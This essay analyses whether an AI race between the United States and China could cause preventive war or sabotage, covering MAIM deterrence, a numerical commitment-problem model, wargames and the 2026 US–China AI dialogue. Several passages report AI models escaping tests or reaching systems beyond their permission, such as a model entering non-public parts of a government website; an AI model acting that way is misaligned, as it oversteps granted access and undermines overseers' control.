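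Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a country with superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might escape nuclear retaliation. A lead of a few months, like the present American one, would not normally give a country that much power, but they expect it to grow through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and each generation designs a better one.

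In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney give reasons why the gap between the leader and a rival might stay small. Progress might remain gradual, as it was from 2022 to 2025, or a rival might steal the leader's model. The rival could also protect its nuclear weapons well enough to strike back.

The political scientist James Fearon develops the nuclear objection in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND. To escape retaliation, a country would have to destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every one launched. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions,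 so even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the chance of success. A perfect missile shield would be harder still, because the enemy could use decoys and missiles that change course, or smuggle a bomb into a port. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win. North Korea is far weaker than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous.

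This argument is persuasive about China, which has more than 600 nuclear warheads and could hide them better long before anyone finished a missile shield. It is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. It also reassures only leaders who believe it, since a government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds an economic objection. A country that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons at a reasonable cost, and might not manage it.

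### Why a rival might not believe a promise

War is puzzling if leaders are rational, because both sides could avoid its damage by settling. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses an imaginary example in which Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. Both would do better to split what is at stake roughly 80–20 than to fight for all of it.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explains why states might fight anyway. They may misjudge each other because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Or they may face a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to keep sharing, but no court or police force can make it keep that promise once it is strong enough to break it.

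Suppose a leader and a laggard dispute a prize worth 1 a year to whoever holds it, and each year of delay reduces the value of a future benefit by a tenth. Holding the prize forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the laggard went to war now, it would have a 50% chance of winning, and the winner would keep the prize forever. The war would also cause the laggard a one-time loss of 1, whether it won or lost. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the laggard.

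The leader wants to buy peace, but the most it can hand over this year is the whole stake, worth 1. From next year it will offer only what the laggard could then get by fighting. If the laggard's chance of winning has changed to *p* by then, that is 10*p* − 1, or 9*p* − 0.9 at today's value. Waiting is worth

1 + 9*p* − 0.9 = 0.1 + 9*p*

which is at least 4 only if *p* is at least about 0.43. A fall from 50% to 40% within a year is therefore enough to cause a war, although both sides would be better off if the leader could bind itself to keep sharing.

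A slow decline is much less dangerous. If the laggard's chance falls from 50% to 20% in one year, waiting is worth only 1.9, so the laggard attacks. If the same decline takes five years, at six points a year, the leader can offer enough each year to prevent an attack. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks. The intelligence recursion matters so much to this debate because it could compress years of decline into months.

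Nuclear weapons change this calculation by making war more costly. If war costs the laggard 5 instead of 1, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0. Taking the stake this year and conceding everything afterwards is worth 1, so the laggard has no motive to attack, however weak it is about to become. The motive disappears once the cost reaches 4. Below that, the cost makes little difference. Even at 3.9, a fall in the laggard's chance of winning from 50% to just under 40% would still cause a war.

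This assumes that the laggard can lose no more than the stake. Suppose its government also expects a dominant rival to overthrow it next year, and counts that as a further loss of 3, or 2.7 at today's value. Waiting is now worth 1 − 2.7 = −1.7. Fighting still costs 5 but averts the overthrow half the time, so it is worth 0 − 1.35 = −1.35, and attacking looks better again. The danger of an attack between nuclear powers therefore depends heavily on whether leaders think their survival is threatened.

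### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States have ways to stop a rival short of all-out war. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, any project that looks like a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

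The sabotage would begin with covert interference in a rival's training runs. If the rival carried on, open cyberattacks would follow, and physical attacks on data centres would be the last resort. Because each side could do this to the other, neither would try for a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to announce these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

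Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of interrupting a project before it succeeds, which makes it closer to Stuxnet than to a nuclear missile. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims: China would expect an American monopoly to leave it almost powerless, it would resort to sabotage to avoid this, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If only the last claim is false, China would still resort to sabotage, but the United States would not back down and the situation would not be stable.

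**Nobody has set a clear threshold for an attack.** A missile launch is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that training a model is a normal business activity today, while bombing a data centre would be an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a usable threshold, and that vague threats can also deter. For example, no state knows exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response, and none has tested the limit.

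The line they propose would be hard to observe. AI already helps speed up its own development, so a foreign government would have to learn when the people in a laboratory had stopped making the decisions. It might also have little time. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years. Gan's figure of 18 months for three racing laboratories is closer to their estimate.

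**Rivals may not be able to see how close a state is to superintelligence.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's supporters underestimate this difficulty. A government may miss a rival's breakthrough, or attack a project that was nowhere near one. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is an example of the second mistake. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes it as a war to stop Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons, but inspectors later found that he had no active nuclear programme.

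Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They hope the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections and devices that report where chips are. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability would require each side to have enough visibility and enough ability to carry out sabotage. If only one side had both, it could stop its rival and continue its own project.

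**Sabotage may not work for long.** Companies can rebuild destroyed data centres, train at several sites at once or move underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think these steps would be hard in the near term, because frontier models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in sites that are too large and hot to hide easily. They also note that a powerful state could block the chip supply for months or years.

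The part of the chip supply that China could most easily block is in Taiwan, but a blockade would leave the chips already in American data centres running, so it would be a poor response to a breakthrough expected within months. Missile strikes on those data centres would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, so China's realistic options are cyberattack and infiltration.

Stealing the model might be more attractive than either. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article called theft arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first.

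**The threat of sabotage may not deter a state.** Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives in to the threat loses its programme, much as it would through sabotage, so it might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would still force the state to spend heavily on protection and might steer it towards less alarming methods. They add that if the state continued regardless, others would at least know its intentions. They accept that a determined state might still try for a monopoly, but the attempt would be slower and more expensive.

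**Sabotage could escalate.** In 2018 the United States said it might answer certain severe non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney think a damaging cyberattack could qualify. China's leaders might then choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that graduated steps, explained beforehand, are safer than improvising in a crisis.

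*Superintelligence Strategy* also says that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. Anonymous sabotage can still do damage, but early sabotage is meant to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and an anonymous warning is hard to act on. The victim might blame the wrong country or assume that a machine had failed.

Better security could make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that it looks like a drastic escalation. This is hard to reconcile with American laboratories' need for stronger security to prevent theft and stop their own models from escaping.

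These objections weaken the case for expecting stability more than the case for expecting sabotage. Governments already spy on each other's technology and prepare cyberattacks, so they don't need a new doctrine to interfere with a rival's AI. But they are much less likely to do so in orderly steps that both sides understand.

### What would make an attack more or less likely

Much of the later work concerns what leaders believe. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that affect the risk of preventive war and apply them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarises their conclusion as being that the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Briefing politicians on how much AI could do may therefore make them more willing to attack.

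RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure.

Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the 2025 collection, points out that leaders who want to stop a rival must also decide that using force is worth the risk. China's leaders might not want to stop the United States. They could let American companies pay for the early development, then copy the results and expect to put them to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy what they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

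Two other contributors disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's conclusion depends more on openness than on speed. A fast race gives each side more reason to hide its progress, and a race that was both fast and secret would weaken the laggard's position sooner while still leaving each side unsure how close the other was.

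Mueller groups ways to prevent an attack into protection, threats of retaliation and reassurance. Protection has to cover many weak points, since an attacker can choose the easiest. It also deters poorly when an attacker loses almost nothing by trying, as with some cyberattacks. A threat to retaliate is credible against a missile strike but weak against sabotage that could pass for an accident. Reassurance could include openness about AI projects or agreements to share technology. Such agreements would address the commitment problem most directly if anyone could enforce them.

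Mazarr favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of sabotage in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) focus on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop countermeasures against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whether or not it wins the race. A country that could survive losing the race would have less reason to attack, so resilience is useful to the country that is behind as well as the one that is ahead.

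Formal models show why restraint is difficult. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models a race in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) allows for sabotage and finds that mutual sabotage becomes the dominant outcome. He then adds dangers to both sides, such as misuse or loss of control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. The outcome could therefore change if leaders came to fear the technology as much as they fear their rivals.

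### Wargames and surveys

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play senior members of the US National Security Council who must agree on advice to the president during an AI crisis, according to RAND's account of four runs of one scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a different scenario, Two Moonshots. Players who thought AGI would give the first country to build it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. This fits the theory that such beliefs create the danger, but "aggressive" can mean many things besides military action. The players who favoured a more aggressive response may also have been more hawkish to begin with.

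TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players represent governments and AI companies. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers took part in Paris. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

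The American team's choice is mildly informative because the players made it themselves. The moderator set the higher odds of invasion, so those odds reflect the game designers' assumptions about China. The real chip controls did not prompt large Chinese exercises around Taiwan. The facilitators have since reviewed 43 games and found races destabilising, but repeating a game doesn't test the assumptions built into it.

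A player of another tabletop game compared two versions. In one, a capable American government that feared AI led an international pause, and people kept control. In the other, the Chinese government was the capable one that feared AI, and it also considered American dominance unacceptable, but the AI systems won easily. China had less leverage to get a treaty because it had less compute and international influence. Two games prove little, but they suggest that a state may foresee a danger and still be unable to stop it.

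Surveys can reach many more people, though their questions are usually less relevant. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked 762 people in Britain and 1,273 in the United States about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. They varied the description at random and asked whether respondents would support a strike on the country's nuclear sites. Support was 11 to 13 percentage points lower when the country was a democracy. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the target's type of government affected opinion. A strike on China would therefore probably meet less public resistance than one on a democracy, though people may fear a data centre less than a nuclear weapon.

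Expert surveys about war rarely isolate AI. In an Atlantic Council survey published in 2025, about 40% of some 350 strategists and forecasters expected another world war within ten years. They could have been thinking of Taiwan or Ukraine, so the result is weak evidence on whether AI raises the risk.

In the CNAS report, Jacob Stokes recommends that the US government run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. He also said at an online event that agencies should work out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the report's recommendation as a call to consider bombing Chinese data centres, but the report recommends only an exercise.

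Such an exercise could show officials, before a crisis, that they lack the information to make the decision. But Chinese officials could take it as evidence that Washington is planning an attack. That attack would fit the pattern of most past attacks on nuclear programmes, in which the leading state struck the one behind.

### Would a clear lead be safer?

Some strategists think the best protection against such a war is for one side to have a large lead. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety and allow Washington to offer China a deal. Amodei similarly proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, that a coalition of democracies use its advantage in chips and AI to gain military superiority, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing.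 Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, stresses how differently the United States and China approach the moral questions AI raises, which gives supporters of an American lead another reason to care who wins.

The numerical example partly supports them. If the laggard's chance of winning a war is already 20% or less, fighting is worth at most 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, and the leader can match that by handing over this year's stake. The laggard then has no reason to attack, however much weaker it expects to become. A close race is more dangerous because the laggard still has a good chance of winning and may soon lose that chance.

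But in the example, a sudden move from near equality to a clear lead triggers war, so the leader would have to gain its lead early or slowly. There is some evidence that this is possible, since the American lead in compute is already large and China has not gone beyond economic coercion. However, Beijing may tolerate a lead in chips but not a superintelligence built with them.

A clear lead also leaves the commitment problem unsolved. A laggard with no hope of winning a war has to live with whatever the leader decides, and for that reason it may turn to sabotage instead. Fearon's argument is useful here, since a China that could still destroy American cities would not depend entirely on American promises. A leader that wanted others to accept its lead would therefore have good reason not to undermine their nuclear deterrents.

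In principle, a coalition could make more believable promises than one country, because several governments would have to agree to break them. That works only if the members share control of the models. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed that they don't, so for now a promise from a coalition of democracies would depend largely on the American president.

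## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

In 2026, while strategists argued about whether China would sabotage an American AI project, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. That same year, Chinese models came within months of American ones and the United States tightened its chip controls again. The agreement suggests that a closer race does not simply make states more hostile.

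### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little change, since neither government was planning to give that decision to a machine, and it included no inspections. But both governments confirmed it in nearly the same words. The broader military agreement that Trump's government announced two years later lacks such confirmation from both sides.

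### The September agreement

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two delegations planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models.

The next talks took place in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. China's commerce ministry said that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led them as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes them as the first of their kind, but they were the first only in the trade channel, since diplomats and security officials had held the earlier talks in Geneva. Trade negotiators meet much more often than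 those officials, so the AI talks gained a working channel, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt them.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the incident channel, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. The two governments' statements differ slightly.

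| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| What they cover | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warnings | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) does not use the term, and Chinese accounts of Xi's remarks in November still had him saying "artificial intelligence".

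If "SI" is just another name for AI, the two governments promised the same thing. If it means only the most advanced systems, an incident involving an older model, such as an attack on a hospital, might fall under Beijing's promise but not Washington's. Trump said he discussed superintelligence with Xi in November but did not define the term, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

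China's foreign ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In an emergency, this military communication could matter as much as the AI channel, because soldiers might have to respond to an apparent attack before anyone knew that an AI model had caused it.

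### Did the November round take place?

On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, when the new dialogue would meet. She told the reporter to ask the department responsible.

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, telling the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary of the September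 agreement had mentioned neither testing nor human judgement.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements.

The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view and reports no agreement on military AI, although it does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. BigGo Finance says the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but Xinhua mentions none.

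Neither government seems to have announced a separate November round of the dialogue. Officials may have met privately, or the leaders may have counted their own conversation as the round, so outsiders can't tell whether the two countries kept the first date they had set.

Bessent also describes the military agreement in two different ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version could cover a ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, where waiting for a person might sink the ship. The second covers little more than the decision to start a battle, which no government wants to leave to software. Both governments could sign the second version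 without changing anything they do, so the leaders more likely meant that one.

### What is missing

The two governments have not said publicly which incidents they must report, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

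Such accidents have already happened. OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might well have suspected American spies. Another model's access to the internet prompted OpenAI's second pause, which was under way while Xi was in Washington. The public terms of the channel do not make clear whether either event would require a warning.

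Writing a reporting threshold is difficult but possible. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed which nuclear accidents and unexplained radar signals each had to report at once. California's SB 53 defines the "critical safety incidents" that large AI developers must report to the state, but it normally gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A warning meant to prevent retaliation would have to arrive much faster, and the US government can't warn China about an incident that a company hasn't reported to it.

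A government may not believe even a fast warning. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could say that the model had escaped from a laboratory, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. The claim would be more convincing if it reached Beijing before Chinese engineers noticed the intrusion, or if it came with the laboratory's records. But a company has good reason to withhold those records, because a rival might learn from them how the model works.

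Staffing matters because a channel helps only if the person at the other end has permission to answer. The two countries have had trouble with this before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers and China refused.

There is also no public plan for verification. An inspector could count chips in a data centre, but would find it very hard to check whether an officer had considered a machine's advice or simply approved it. In Gan's model, whether a joint pause is possible depends on the cost of monitoring, and nothing public suggests that the two governments have begun to discuss monitoring.

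The United States and China have not committed to slowing down AI development as part of their dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Chip controls and the United Nations speech

Washington announced its limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips days before the Shenzhen meeting, and they took effect on the day of the meeting. The leaders were still friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and some hand-holding. Bessent praised the military agreement in an interview, where he also said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

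In Shenzhen, Trump repeated the objection to global AI rules he had made at the United Nations in September, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

His UN speech and his agreement with Xi are compatible because a channel between two governments gives no international body authority over American companies, and either president can stop using it. These limits also explain why the agreement was easy to reach and contains so little.

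The talks may have helped limit the damage from the chip rule, since China did not retaliate at once as it had against some earlier rules. But the more important reason is probably that China also had a trade truce to protect. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new controls and the unfinished tariff deal to test how long the goodwill lasts.

### Why the two governments talked

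Each side explains the talks in its own favor. In May, Bessent said that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. By July, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing its lead (Asia Times, 2026).

In Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), columnist Zhang Yue makes a more neutral version of the argument, that as the two countries' abilities converge, their companies compete harder but their governments have more need to manage risks together. This is sensible advice, but the dates suggest that near-parity was not the main cause of the talks. The Geneva meeting took place when the American lead was larger. After DeepSeek's R1 made the gap look small in January 2025, the two governments waited 16 months before they discussed AI guardrails in Beijing.

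Fear of accidents fits the dates better. The May discussion of keeping powerful models from criminals followed the announcement of Mythos, and the incident channel followed a summer in which American models broke out of their tests. Worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the September agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has been more cautious. On the American side, Bessent and other officials may be more worried than the president.

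The trade talks probably brought the right people together, and the incidents of 2026 gave them a reason to discuss AI. At the September summit, the two countries also extended their tariff truce by two months and advanced a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China promised to buy American coal. Leaders who meet several times a year to protect a truce have good reason to add an agreement that requires little of them. But trade alone can't explain the AI talks, because the truce of October 2025 created no AI dialogue.

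### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have increasingly stayed out of broader AI agreements. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in Britain in 2023, as did the EU. In February 2025 China signed the final statement of the Paris summit, but the United States refused. Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026.

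Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

Since Canada is one of the six, at least 22 of the EU's 27 members did not join. They may have seen little need for a voluntary promise, because the AI Act already requires the makers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. On incident reporting, the EU is ahead of both the Paris Call and the US–China channel. But it is not part of the US–China dialogue, so it could learn of an accident at a Chinese laboratory later than the United States does.

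On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Trump has already rejected anything resembling global control. China has made several global governance proposals of its own and would probably be more open to a UN process, but it might not accept independent inspectors in its laboratories.

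The Paris Call is more specific than the US–China agreement about what its members should do. But the US–China channel could matter more in a crisis, because it connects the two governments with authority over nearly all frontier developers.

### Will the talks matter?

The optimists mostly value regular dialogue itself. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that regular contact between lower-level officials could make stability less dependent on the two leaders' friendship. After the Beijing summit, Fudan University researchers had called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, even though the summit produced few details on AI.

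In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, written before the November talks were due, 玉渊谭天, a Chinese commentator with links to state media, says that for a serious dialogue the two countries should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. A Chinese source close to the negotiations said there had been too little time for such details in September. The commentator also quotes a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who thinks his state could build trust with China before the federal government does. Trump is unlikely to welcome this, as he has been trying to override California's AI laws.

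Zhang proposes separating "competitive red lines" from a list of subjects for cooperation. Advanced chips and military AI would stay off limits, while the two sides would work together on testing, labels for AI-generated content and basic science. Kyle Chan of Brookings would start smaller, with sharing non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could delay even that.

Pessimists think the rivalry will continue as before. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima argued in May that the agreement to talk about AI safety itself showed how fiercely the two countries compete. The CSIS commentary *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither government's summary of the Beijing summit mentioned the contest over technology.

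An earlier agreement gives each camp some support. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets, and they set up regular talks and a hotline. The security company FireEye found far fewer Chinese break-ins by the following year, though the decline had begun before the deal. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Security companies could detect and count break-ins, but foreigners may see no trace of an accident inside an AI laboratory.

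The talks are therefore more likely to prevent a misunderstanding than to slow the race, but the two governments have so far done little to prepare even for that. Naming the officials who will respond to messages on the channel would be easy and would reveal no secrets. If the governments can't do that before Trump and Xi's next meeting, due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, the pessimists will have a stronger case.
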